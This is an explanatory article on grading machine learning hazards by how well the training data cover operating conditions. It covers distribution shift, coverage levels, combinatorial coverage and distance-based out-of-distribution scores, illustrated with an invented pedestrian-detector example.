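# Grading AI hazards by how well training data cover the operating inputs

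## Risk, distribution shift and the case for grading by data coverage

Grading by data coverage is a way to assess the hazards of a machine learning system, which is software that learns its behaviour from examples. An assessor groups the situations in which the system will operate by how well the training data represent them, then weighs each group against the harm that a failure there could cause. The method draws on the risk matrix from safety engineering, a table that turns severity and likelihood into a priority. It also uses the machine learning theory of distribution shift, which describes how the data a system receives in use can differ from its training data. No standard appears to prescribe the whole method, and the closest published work is Andrew Lohn's 2020 proposal of qualitative levels for inputs unlike the training data.

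The following example and its numbers are invented for illustration. A small delivery vehicle drives slowly through a city and relies on a camera-based detector to identify pedestrians.

### Hazard, severity and likelihood

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. *Understanding risk assessment*, a beginner's guide from the Institution of Occupational Safety and Health (IOSH), uses the example of a wet floor. The wet floor is the hazard, and the risk combines the likelihood and severity of the harm it could cause. Blocking off the floor makes harm less likely but leaves the hazard in place, while cleaning up the spill removes the hazard. IOSH advises assessors to judge likelihood from past experience, accident reports and how often workers encounter the hazard.

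A risk matrix combines the two judgements. One axis runs from minor injury to death, the other from very unlikely to almost certain, and each cell holds a rating. In its worked example, IOSH rates the wet floor, with warning signs already up, as moderate and requires it to be cleaned up immediately. The US military uses the same kind of table in MIL-STD-882E, its system safety standard. In that matrix, as reproduced in a briefing from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a frequent mishap is rated high if it is catastrophic and medium if it is negligible. Such ratings set priorities, but IOSH cautions that they are not exact calculations.

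Likelihood already covers more than one quantity here. *Hazard and Risk*, a page from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, lists the potential harm, how many times people are exposed to the hazard and how many people are exposed. A very slippery floor in a corridor that nobody uses is unlikely to injure anyone.

### Why likelihood is hard to state for software

Engineers can estimate the risk of a wet floor from accident records, and the failure rate of a worn brake pad from measurements of other pads. A faulty program typically fails whenever it receives inputs that trigger the fault and works otherwise, so its likelihood of failure is the likelihood of receiving those inputs. Engineers usually can't estimate that likelihood, because if they knew which inputs triggered the fault, they would repair the program. MIL-STD-882E therefore grades software by how much control it has over a hazard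 instead of by its probability of failure.

Conventional software comes with a specification, a statement of what the program should do in given situations. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, trace much of the difficulty with learned systems to the lack of one. Verification compares a program with its specification, and validation checks that the specification captures what people want from the system. The developers of a learned system choose a data set and a training objective, and its behaviour follows from these, so there is no explicit specification to verify it against. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) also concludes, from an engineering perspective, that the training examples are the specification, and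 that it is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible combination of inputs. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, cite a review of automotive functional safety in which about 40% of software safety methods did not apply to machine learning models.

A second difficulty is that developers cannot fix a single wrong output of a learned model the way a programmer can correct a single wrong line of code. Assessors have to judge performance as a rate over many cases, and that rate depends on the mix of cases. Kroll and Berzins imagine a model that identifies aircraft parts and sees mostly parts from fixed-wing aircraft. It could get every helicopter part wrong and still score well overall. They also describe a targeting system that developers test on land in a temperate zone but users take to sea or near deserts, where dust clouds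 are common though they were rare in the tests.

Their remedy is to break the error rate down by subgroup. This takes domain knowledge, because somebody has to decide which groups matter. For the delivery vehicle, an engineer has to think of rain at night before anyone can count how often it appears in the data.

### How operating data can differ from training data

Here *x* is an input, such as a camera image, and *y* is the correct answer, such as "pedestrian". The training distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) describes how often each pairing of input and answer occurs in the source of the training data. The operating distribution *q*(*x*, *y*) describes how often each pairing occurs when the system is in use. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the general definition of distribution shift, which is that the two distributions differ (*p*(*x*, *y*) ≠ *q*(*x*,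 *y*)).

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce, {*x* : *p*(*x*) > 0}. If developers gathered all their images in a city where it never snows, snow scenes lie outside the support of the training distribution. In practice engineers see only a finite data set, so they have to use absence from the data as a proxy for absence from the support.

A joint distribution can be factored as *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*∣*x*) or as *p*(*y*)*p*(*x*∣*y*). The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed. The formulas below follow *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York. The examples use the invented vehicle.

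| Kind of shift | Formula | Example | Does the mix of inputs change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | *p*(*x*) ≠ *q*(*x*), *p*(*y*∣*x*) = *q*(*y*∣*x*) | Deliveries move from daytime to night | Yes |
| Label shift | *p*(*y*) ≠ *q*(*y*), *p*(*x*∣*y*) = *q*(*x*∣*y*) | A market street has pedestrians in far more images, though they look the same as before | Usually |
| Concept shift | *p*(*x*) = *q*(*x*), *p*(*y*∣*x*) ≠ *q*(*y*∣*x*) | The operator decides that people on standing scooters now count as pedestrians | No |

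Researchers apply these terms more loosely than the table's definitions allow. For example, Kroll and Berzins discuss their dust clouds under concept drift. But a dust cloud changes the inputs without changing the correct answers, so it is covariate shift by the York formulas.

Covariate shift also takes in two situations that matter very differently for safety. The density ratio *w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) compares how often operation produces an input with how often the training source does. As long as every operating input lies within the training support, the ratio is finite, and the average loss in operation equals a weighted average over the training distribution:

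E_q[loss] = E_p[*w*(*x*) · loss]

Liu and colleagues describe training methods that use such weights to emphasize inputs that will be common in use. Outside the training support, *p*(*x*) is zero and the ratio is undefined, so reweighting existing examples cannot make up for the missing ones. If the vehicle's training data include some night scenes, the move to night deliveries changes the proportions of familiar inputs; otherwise, it introduces inputs outside the training support.

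Methods that look only at inputs can miss concept shift. Kroll and Berzins give a maintenance example in which a temperature anomaly in a warehouse makes the temperature-sensitive aircraft components stored there more likely to fail. A model built on earlier data will underestimate that likelihood. Unless its inputs include storage history, the components will look exactly like the ones it learned from, so every input would get a good coverage grade even though the predictions were wrong. Label shift is easier to notice because *p*(*x*) is the sum of *p*(*y*)*p*(*x*∣*y*) over all answers, so a change in *p*(*y*) normally changes the distribution of inputs. To catch concept shift, somebody has to keep checking recent predictions against correct answers. Kroll and Berzins observe that developers rarely have a continuing supply of correct answers, and that the cost of human annotation tempts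 organisations to cut it back.

### What coverage tells an assessor

The case for grading by coverage rests on what a test result can support. The quantity of interest is the generalization error *R*(*h*), the probability that a model *h* gives a wrong answer on an input from some distribution. Mohseni and colleagues note that nobody can usually compute it directly, because the distribution is unknown, so developers estimate it from the share of errors on a held-out test set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says how good the estimate is. With *m* independent test examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error lies within

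√(ln(2/δ) / 2*m*)

of the true one. For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 that is about 4.3 percentage points. The result holds for any fixed model, however complicated, but only if the test examples come from the distribution in question. A test on examples from *p* carries no such promise about *q*.

In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) bases his criticism of current practice on this limit. Safety engineers begin by defining the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. They divide it into scenarios and assess the hazards of each. Machine learning developers have tended to pool data from as many sources as they can find, often collected by others for different purposes. Even an enormous pool may cover parts of the ODD badly. Dietterich argues that if the system then operates mostly in those parts, the error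 can be arbitrarily large.

A model can have a low pooled error rate and still fail on every input in one region. Suppose that region makes up 2% of the pooled data. Its errors add only two percentage points to the pooled error rate, but a system that operates entirely in that region will fail every time.

An assessor can therefore use coverage to judge where test results are reliable. Where the data represent a condition well and operating inputs stay close to them, the measured error rate is evidence of how the system will perform in use. As coverage falls, that rate becomes weaker evidence and eventually none. Dietterich proposes deliberately collecting data until every scenario is well covered, which is better where possible. Grading is for conditions that remain poorly covered after collection stops because they are rare, dangerous to film or unforeseen.

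An input can lie inside the operational design domain (ODD) and still be poorly covered by the training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for Europe. A Chinese sign lies outside its ODD, while a rare European sign lies inside it but appears in only a few training images. They also describe a case where the training data are adequate but the model has still failed to learn a sign.

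That last case limits what good coverage proves. Dietterich proposes a check on how a model behaves between neighbouring training examples *x*₁ and *x*₂. An engineer looks for the mixture of the two, with α between 0 and 1, at which the model's output departs furthest from a straight line between its outputs at the two ends:

max over α of | *f*(α*x*₁ + (1 − α)*x*₂) − (α*f*(*x*₁) + (1 − α)*f*(*x*₂)) |

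A small value suggests that the model behaves smoothly in the gap. He warns that the available method for solving this problem may not scale to large models. Good coverage makes a measured failure rate believable, but the rate may still be too high.

### Exposure, failure rate and confidence

Assessors may use "likelihood of failure" to mean any of three quantities. Exposure is how often the system meets a given condition. The conditional failure rate is the share of those encounters in which the system fails. Confidence is how sure the assessor can be of that rate. Exposure multiplied by the conditional failure rate gives the expected number of failures, and only some of those failures will injure anyone.

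Suppose the delivery vehicle's developers test the detector on 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, split in the same proportions as the training data: 980 in daylight and 20 in rain at night. It misses 10 people in daylight and 4 in the rain, for a pooled miss rate of 1.4%. The company then opens an evening route on which 40% of encounters happen in rain at night and the rest in daylight. If the miss rate in each condition stays the same, the detector will miss about 86 people in every 1,000 encounters. The pooled rate rises because a larger share of encounters happen in rain at night, even though the model is unchanged and performs as well as before in each condition.

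Distribution shift can also improve performance. With the same numbers, a vehicle that worked only in daylight would miss about 1% of pedestrians, less than the pooled test estimate. Kroll and Berzins write that performance in real scenarios is necessarily lower than test estimates, which is too strong as a general rule.

Coverage affects the conditional failure rate because training usually minimises the average error. The National Academies explain that statistical learning does this by accepting worse performance on rare cases in exchange for better performance on common ones. When the rare cases become common in use, the overall error rate rises. Their example is a medical imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients and then used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients.

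Coverage affects confidence in test results because developers often split one pool of data into training and test sets. A condition that is scarce in training is then also scarce in testing, so the test measures the miss rate least precisely where the model is weakest. The daylight result, 10 misses in 980, is compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.9% (an exact 95% interval). The result for rain at night, 4 misses in 20, is compatible with a rate between about 6% and 44%. The National Academies recommend that a separate team set its own requirements for the verification data, which helps keep the test set from having the same gaps as the training set.

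A coverage grade does not measure exposure, or how often the vehicle will meet a condition, even though an assessor may need a rough idea of that frequency to assign the grade. Rain at night is twenty times as common on the evening route as in the training data, but a condition that rose from one encounter in 10,000 to one in 500 would have the same ratio and call for a very different level of concern. A condition absent from the training data can also be common in use. For example, a vehicle whose developers gathered their images in a snowless city could meet snow often in its first northern winter. The detector might handle snow well, but with no snow encounters in the test, its failure rate there could be anything from zero to 100%.

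## Defining the levels and sorting operating conditions into them

The simplest scale of coverage has two grades, inside the training distribution and outside it. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, gives a reason to use more. He took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and blurred, darkened, partly covered or otherwise degraded them in ten ways, each at ten strengths. He ran five existing image classifiers on the results. Their accuracy generally fell gradually as the damage increased, though at different rates for different kinds of damage. A two-grade scale would treat slightly and badly blurred images alike.

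### Lohn's five levels

Safety standards often assign a function a safety integrity level (SIL), which limits how often it may fail. The limit is expressed in failures per hour for functions in continuous use and in failures per use for functions needed only occasionally. For AI, Lohn suggests adding levels based on how far an input departs from the training distribution. Certifiers would define degrees of departure, estimate how often the system will encounter each one, and set the performance required for it.

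Lohn names five possible degrees: In-Distribution, Near-Distribution, Somewhat OOD (out-of-distribution), Far OOD and Very Far OOD. He mentions numerical distances between data sets, but thinks certifiers may only be able to judge distance qualitatively. Car makers already do this when they rate exposure to a hazard from very low to high. Developers could then measure performance at each level on real examples, perhaps with some artificial ones added.

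Lohn does not say where one level ends and the next begins, so two engineers could disagree about whether rain at night is Near-Distribution or Somewhat OOD, and neither could show that the other was wrong. His scale also has no separate level for a familiar condition that becomes much more common in use.

### Categories from aviation

Another option is to sort inputs by where they lie relative to the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD). Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, define six such categories, which they expected to become reference terms in an aviation standard then in preparation. Their example is a model for use during take-off, with two parameters, altitude and Mach number (airspeed divided by the local speed of sound). The component that contains the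 model has to handle Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Take-off data from below sea level are too scarce to learn from, so the designers restrict the model itself to altitudes at or above sea level.

| Category | Where the input lies | Take-off example | What designers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft | Show that the model generalises to unseen examples; monitor for particular inputs it handled badly in tests |
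| Edge case | On the boundary, with one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft | Require correct behaviour; monitor for extreme values and provide a backup |
| Corner case | At a corner, with two or more parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft | The same as for edge cases, if the corner can occur in practice |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft | Keep it out of training and away from the model; study outliers from service in case the domain should include them |
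| Inlier | Inside the domain because of a data error | A scaling error turns 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft | Keep it out of training; cross-check against independent inputs |
| Novelty | Apparently inside, because the domain lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft gets a response suited to Mach 0.225 | Identify the parameters thoroughly; check whether outputs leave their permitted range |

Some corners cannot occur. For example, an aircraft at Mach 0 and 15,000 feet would need a runway at that altitude, and none exists, so Kaakai and colleagues count that corner as an outlier.

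The novelty example arises because the designers left air temperature out of the parameters. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number, and a model that receives only altitude and Mach number cannot distinguish warm air from cold. Kaakai and colleagues warn that monitoring may not detect novelties during operation. If a monitor could recognise them, the designers would already have made the relevant feature a parameter.

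The same input can fall into different categories for different components. A take-off from below sea level is an outlier for the model, but it can be nominal for the component that contains the model, which must then handle the take-off some other way. Similarly, the delivery vehicle may have to handle snow, for example by stopping, even if its pedestrian detector cannot.

Engineers need the aviation categories to find mistakes in the data and in the domain, but they need a count of examples to judge coverage, because the categories do not measure how much training data there is. An edge case with thousands of examples is better covered than a nominal input with none nearby. An inlier would even get a good coverage grade, since its error has moved it among familiar values.

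### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 is a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example because a sensor works poorly in low sun. It divides scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and improve the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also search for unknown hazardous scenarios and show that few are likely to remain.

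Whether engineers know about a scenario is separate from whether the training data cover it. Developers in a city without snow know that snow exists but may have no pictures of it. Their data may also include many images of people on mobility scooters, even though nobody thought to list scooters as a condition.

An assessor can only grade conditions that somebody has listed. Even if the training data cover every listed condition well, an unlisted one may cause an accident. Road trials and incident reports help engineers find missing conditions, which better grading of the listed ones cannot do.

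### Tests for the coverage levels

Engineers can assign the coverage levels C1 to C4 repeatably by counting. A condition *c* is a combination of parameter values, such as night, rain and street. Let *n*(*c*) be the number of training examples that match it, and let *w*(*c*) be its density ratio, its share of operation divided by its share of the training data. The assessor chooses a minimum count *n*_min and a ratio limit *w*_max, then applies the tests from the top of the table and stops at the first one the condition meets.

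| Level | Test |
|---|---|
| C4, far out-of-distribution | At least one value in the condition appears in fewer than *n*_min training examples |
| C3, near out-of-distribution | Each value appears at least *n*_min times, but *n*(*c*) < *n*_min |
| C2, covariate shift | *n*(*c*) ≥ *n*_min, but *w*(*c*) > *w*_max |
| C1, covered | *n*(*c*) ≥ *n*_min and *w*(*c*) ≤ *w*_max |

The labels and tests are illustrative. C5 covers inputs that someone has chosen to make the system fail, and it needs separate treatment because a count does not measure intent.

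*Coverage*, in the documentation of DataEval, a software library for evaluating image data sets, gives a good example of C3. A data set contains many images of cows, but only one or two show cows on beaches. An ordinary check of the labels would probably find nothing wrong.

Treating a value with only a few examples as absent is a sensible choice for learned systems. In conventional software, one test containing a faulty combination is often enough to expose the fault. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a learned model adjusts its weights through repeated examples, so a single occurrence may have no noticeable effect on it.

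There is no general rule for how high to set the minimum. DataEval's suggested minimum for counting an image as covered is 20 to 50 similar images. A condition such as rain at night includes many dissimilar scenes, so it should need far more. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace proposed dividing an ODD into subspaces and checking that each contains enough examples. However, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in their case study, EASA and Collins Aerospace judged this by looking at a plot and did not specify how finely to divide the ODD.

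Reaching the minimum does not guarantee good performance either. In a pilot study using one open-source data set and several classical learning algorithms, Lanus and colleagues found that an uneven spread of combinations could improve or worsen performance, and that adding more data did not always remove these effects.

Checking full combinations also becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. Ten parameters with three values each produce 59,049 full combinations but only 405 pairs of values. For a domain of that size, an assessor can apply the C3 test to every pair or triple of values within a condition, but this misses gaps that involve more parameters.

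### The density ratio of a condition

Covariate shift is a difference between two whole distributions. Nobody can look at one photograph of a rainy dusk and say whether it has shifted, because the same photograph could come from training or from operation. An assessor can, however, compare how often the two sources produce rainy dusks. If *P*(*c*) is the condition's share of training examples and *Q*(*c*) its share of operating encounters, then

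*w*(*c*) = *Q*(*c*) / *P*(*c*)

This equals the average of the ratio *w*(*x*) over the training inputs that match the condition. An average of 8 means the condition is eight times as common in operation as in the training data.

The count has to be checked before the ratio, because with only three training examples, adding or removing one changes the ratio substantially, and with none the ratio is undefined.

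Developers can count training examples, but they have to estimate the operating shares. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) suggests an order of preference for the equivalent step in aviation. Engineers use real operating data if they have them, otherwise representative simulations, then a physically reasonable assumption, and finally expert judgement or domain standards. They record where each estimate came from and mark the parameter as undefined if none of these sources is available.

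Suppose the delivery company runs a pilot of 500 encounters and finds 40 in rain at dusk. The measured share is 8%, and the true share is probably between about 6% and 11%. If rain at dusk makes up 1% of the training data, the ratio of the two shares is probably between about 6 and 11, so the condition fails a limit of 3 even at the low end. The same pilot would be nearly useless for estimating the share of snow. If that share were 0.2%, the pilot would include one encounter in snow on average, so local weather records would give a better estimate.

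### Grading the detector's conditions

The following numbers are invented. The detector's training set has 200,000 examples and, unlike the data in the earlier example, contains no rain at night. Its developers list three parameters: light (day, dusk or night), weather (dry, rain or snow) and place (street or campus). Before looking at any test results, they set the minimum count at 500 and the density ratio limit at 3.

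The table leaves out place because streets account for 70% of examples in every condition, both in training and in operation. Even the smallest group with any data, rain at dusk on campus, has 600 examples.

| Condition | Share of training data | Share of operation | Density ratio | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 60% | 45% | 0.75 | C1 |
| Day, rain | 12% | 12% | 1 | C1 |
| Dusk, dry | 12% | 15% | 1.25 | C1 |
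| Night, dry | 15% | 18% | 1.2 | C1 |
| Dusk, rain | 1% | 8% | 8 | C2 |
| Night, rain | 0% | 1.8% | Undefined | C3 |
| Snow, in any light | 0% | 0.2% | Undefined | C4 |

Overall, 90% of operation is C1, 8% is C2, 1.8% is C3 and 0.2% is C4. Rain at dusk has 2,000 training examples, so the detector could reasonably have learned it, but it is eight times as common in operation as in the training data. Rain at night is C3 because the training data include rain and night separately but never together.

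With these shares, an assessor can try Lohn's idea of matching the frequency of each level to a required performance. Lohn gives no formula, but one simple reading is to divide the total acceptable misses equally among the four levels. If the company accepts one missed pedestrian per 100 encounters, each level can contribute misses in up to 0.25% of all encounters. The detector could then miss up to 0.28% of people in C1 conditions, 3.1% in C2 and about 14% in C3. It could miss everyone in snow without exceeding the limit, because snow makes up only 0.2% of encounters.

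A budget based on frequency alone therefore allows too much risk in rare conditions. The pedestrian in the snow faces the same vehicle as everyone else, so the company needs a limit for each condition as well as one for the total.

### Combinatorial coverage

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Virginia Tech have developed a family of measures for gaps like rain at night. The measures come from combinatorial testing, in which software engineers check combinations of a few input values at a time instead of every possible input. In their poster *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) note that accidents involve multiple conditions, and cite a camera that failed to recognise a white truck.

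The basic measure is the share of valid combinations that appear in a data set at least once. In the notation of *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), *D*ᵗ is the set of combinations of *t* values that appear in data set *D*, and *U*ᵗ is the set of all valid ones. The *t*-way combinatorial coverage is

CCᵗ(*D*) = |*D*ᵗ| / |*U*ᵗ|

The detector's operating conditions form 21 pairs: nine of light and weather, six of light and place, and six of weather and place. The training data lack the five pairs that include snow and the pair of night and rain. The remaining 15 give a two-way coverage of 71%.

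That percentage depends heavily on *t*. The same data contain seven of the eight individual values (88%) but only ten of the 18 full combinations (56%). A supplier who reports "88% coverage" without giving *t* leaves out information the buyer needs, because one-way coverage doesn't show that the data lack rain at night.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a metric for comparing two data sets, and used it to help predict how a model trained on one would perform on the other. In a later formulation, set difference combinatorial coverage, the result is the share of combinations in the new data, *D*_T, that are missing from the training data, *D*_S:

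|*D*_Tᵗ \ *D*_Sᵗ| / |*D*_Tᵗ|

The measure is 0 when the training data contain every combination in the new data and 1 when they contain none. If the vehicle eventually meets all 21 pairs, the value is 6/21, or 29%, even though only 2% of its encounters involve a missing pair. The measure gives a snowy campus the same weight as a dry street in daylight, so it is useful for finding gaps but a poor guide to how often they matter.

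Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to include how often each combination occurs. This brings it closer to the tests for C1 to C3, which need counts. Chandrasekaran, Lanus and colleagues (2024) survey uses of combinatorial coverage across the life of a machine learning system and describe it as a possible answer to key limitations in testing such systems. Its value in formal safety assurance is less settled. NIST (2021) offered its coverage difference measures as research tools in a draft guide and left later work to determine which were useful for assurance.

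### Verifying that test data cover the domain

In its guidance, EASA asks aviation developers to show that their test data cover the whole ODD, but it does not prescribe a procedure. The first of the two 2026 papers by Stefani and colleagues provides one. Engineers first merge closely related parameters, such as the type and intensity of rain. They then work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other, remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, and divide each parameter into ranges called bins. Finally, they check whether the data contain at least one example of every remaining combination of bins. The output includes a list of the combinations with no examples, which engineers can turn into new scenarios.

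The researchers tried this on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Physics allowed them to exclude some combinations. If the other aircraft flies level and the pilot's own aircraft can change height by at most 3,200 feet per minute, then a large difference in height cannot become a near-collision within a few seconds. With τ as the time until the aircraft are closest, the largest height difference that still matters is

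*h*_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min · τ)

The limit reaches the full 1,500 feet of the domain at about 26 seconds. The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. Together, these constraints reduced the number of combinations from 192,000 to 76,416.

The data had 1.97 million rows but contained only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62%. The researchers had collected the data for other purposes, so the low coverage was unsurprising. Even so, the result shows that a data set's size is a poor indicator of its coverage, because recordings are concentrated in the same few situations.

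Under this method, one example is enough to cover a combination, so a grader would also need a minimum count. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety, because it shows that somebody tested the system in a region, but not that the system behaved correctly there.

In their second paper, Stefani and colleagues separate completeness (whether the data contain the required combinations) from representativeness (whether the data have the right proportions). For the height difference between two aircraft, the data filled 89.65% of the bins but failed one measure of representativeness. In most of the recorded encounters, the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other in height, while the target distribution was much broader.

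That measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare distributions. It can be written with the density ratio:

*D* = Σ *Q*(*c*) log *w*(*c*)

The failing grade should be treated with some caution. The same data scored "good" on a second measure, Cramér's *V*. The divergence is very sensitive to empty bins, and the researchers admit that the target they assumed was broader than realistic encounters. A density ratio also depends on an assumption, and a poor guess about the operating shares can make adequate data look bad, or the reverse.

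A single total can also hide a condition that is underrepresented in training. In the detector example, using natural logarithms, rain at dusk adds 0.17 to the divergence, while dry daylight subtracts 0.13 because it makes up a larger share of training than of operation, so the two nearly cancel. To find out what to fix, an assessor has to look at the ratio for each condition.

The method checks the representativeness of each parameter separately, so it would not detect the missing rain at night if the overall shares of rain and night were right. Stefani and colleagues leave combinations to the completeness check. They also explain that the chi-squared test works poorly here because even trivial differences are statistically significant in very large data sets. In their study, the test rejected a parameter that matched its target almost perfectly.

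### Deriving the domain from data

Sometimes engineers cannot write down a useful list of parameters and ranges, because the parameters interact in ways that nobody fully understands. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded data instead. They place a smooth function α*ᵢ* around each recorded state, with a value of 1 at the state itself and values close to 0 far away. They combine these into a score:

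α(*x*) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − α*ᵢ*(*x*))

A new state belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using separate data, according to the share of valid states they are willing to exclude by mistake.

They compared the method with a convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data. On collision-avoidance data from which they had removed a region, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from that region. Their method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% after they supplied examples of what to exclude. The hull's errors illustrate the C3 problem, in which each parameter can be within its usual range while the combination falls in a hole in the data. Checking each parameter's range separately would miss the hole too.

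Christensen and colleagues' method has the opposite fault because it leaves out valid conditions that nobody recorded. With a threshold meant to exclude 10% of states like the recorded ones, it recognised only 59% of the test points inside the known domain of the vertical system. They caution that the result reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. They also remove repeated records before drawing the boundary, so its shape cannot distinguish C1 from C2, because that distinction depends on how often a condition occurs.

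### How sorting goes wrong

**A missing parameter can hide a gap.** Suppose all the detector's night images come from streets with lamps, and the company then opens a route through an unlit park. The developers never listed street lighting as a parameter, so a dark path counts as "night, dry" and gets C1. If they had listed it, the value "unlit" would be absent from the training data and the path would get C4. Kaakai and colleagues would call this a novelty, and they say that engineers usually discover such cases in testing, while validating the domain or from service data.

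Simplifying a domain can create the same problem. Stefani and colleagues cut 55 million combinations to 192,000 by fixing the system's previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed. That suited their scenarios, in which the other aircraft always flew level. But if an assessor used the same list for aircraft that climb and descend, the list would contain no combinations for those aircraft and so would show no gap for them.

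Engineers can look for missing parameters by adding and removing candidates and checking which ones account for differences in performance. A talk in *Covering Arrays and Combinatorial Testing*, a conference session organised by Ryan Lekivetz, presented a framework for doing this systematically. Standard measures of how much a model relies on each feature may not be a reliable substitute for this testing. In the 2025 pilot study by Lanus and colleagues, these measures did not predict which imbalances would affect performance.

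**Cells can be too coarse.** Rain in daylight makes up 12% of both training and operation, so its ratio is 1 and its grade is C1. But suppose we split it into drizzle and downpours, and downpours are 0.2% of the training data (400 examples) and 4% of operation. Their ratio is 20, and their grade is C4 because the value "downpour" appears in fewer than 500 examples. The combined cell hid this shortage because a surplus of drizzle offset it.

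Cells can also be too fine. As their number grows, each contains fewer examples, until nearly all are C3 or C4 and the grades no longer help set priorities. Stefani and colleagues recommend finer bins for parameters that have more influence on safety. For continuous attributes, *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes* (Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms for finding regions with too little data.

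**People may choose the thresholds after seeing the results.** If the company raises the ratio limit from 3 to 10, rain at dusk becomes C1 and the covered share of operation rises from 90% to 98%. If it lowers the minimum count from 500 to 300, downpours move from C4 to C2. Either change makes the report look better without improving the detector or its data. Merging an empty cell with a full one has the same effect and is harder for a reviewer to notice.

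In their second paper, Stefani and colleagues guard against this by fixing the number of bins through a separate analysis and forbidding changes made to pass the coverage test. They made an exception in their own study, using 100 bins for most parameters but only 20 for the speed of the other aircraft, because its narrow range would have left some bins with too few samples. That is a reasonable statistical motive, but wider bins are also easier to fill.

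The delivery company should therefore write down its parameters, cells and limits, with reasons, before anyone sees test results by condition. It can still correct them later if it records the old and new grades side by side. It should also recalculate the grades with somewhat stricter and looser limits. If a small change moves a condition to a different level, it is safer to keep the worse grade until there are enough data to decide.

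## Measuring how far a single input lies from the training data

A coverage grade for a condition applies to every input that fits the description, so it can mislead if the description leaves out something relevant. The unlit park path got C1 because nobody had listed street lighting. A picture of that path would still look unlike the lamp-lit streets in the training data, and an out-of-distribution detector, a program that compares pictures directly, might pick up the difference. It scores each input by how much it differs from the training data and raises an alarm if the score passes a cut-off.

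Most detectors for images compare features instead of pixels, because a slight movement of the camera changes almost every pixel while the scene stays the same. A neural network turns an image into a series of lists of numbers. The features, written φ(*x*), are the last list before the answer, which often has a few hundred entries. However, because training encourages a network to keep whatever helps with its task, two scenes that differ in some other way may have almost identical features.

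### Distance to the nearest training examples

The simplest score is the straight-line distance from the new input to its *k*-th nearest training example:

*s*(*x*) = ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*x*₍ₖ₎)‖

With *k* = 1, one stray or mislabelled example can make all nearby inputs look familiar, so developers often choose a larger *k*. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the data, but it requires storing the training set's features (200,000 lists for the invented vehicle's detector) and searching them for every new image.

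Euclidean distance misleads when features have different scales, because a feature that runs into the thousands will outweigh one that runs from 0 to 1. It can also become less able to separate near examples from far ones as the number of features grows. If 10,000 features varied independently, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between two random inputs would be about 141, give or take 1, so every training example would be about equally far from a new input. Real features are correlated, which makes the problem milder. If night images are more thinly spread than daytime ones, a single distance cut-off will also produce more false alarms at night.

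### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how much each feature normally varies. With μ as the mean of the training features and Σ as their covariance matrix, which records how the features vary alone and together, the distance of a point *z* = φ(*x*) is

*D*(*z*) = √((*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ))

Take two uncorrelated features with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The formula then divides each deviation by its standard deviation before combining them:

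*D*(2, 0) = √((2/1)² + (0/0.1)²) = 2

*D*(0, 1) = √((0/1)² + (1/0.1)²) = 10

The point (0, 1) is closer in ordinary distance, but it is ten standard deviations from the mean on a feature that hardly varies. If the features are normally distributed, about 14% of familiar inputs score above 2 and almost none score above 10.

Correlations between features also affect the score. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) scores about 1.0, while (1, −1) scores about 4.5 because its values are ordinary separately but unusual in combination, as with rain at night.

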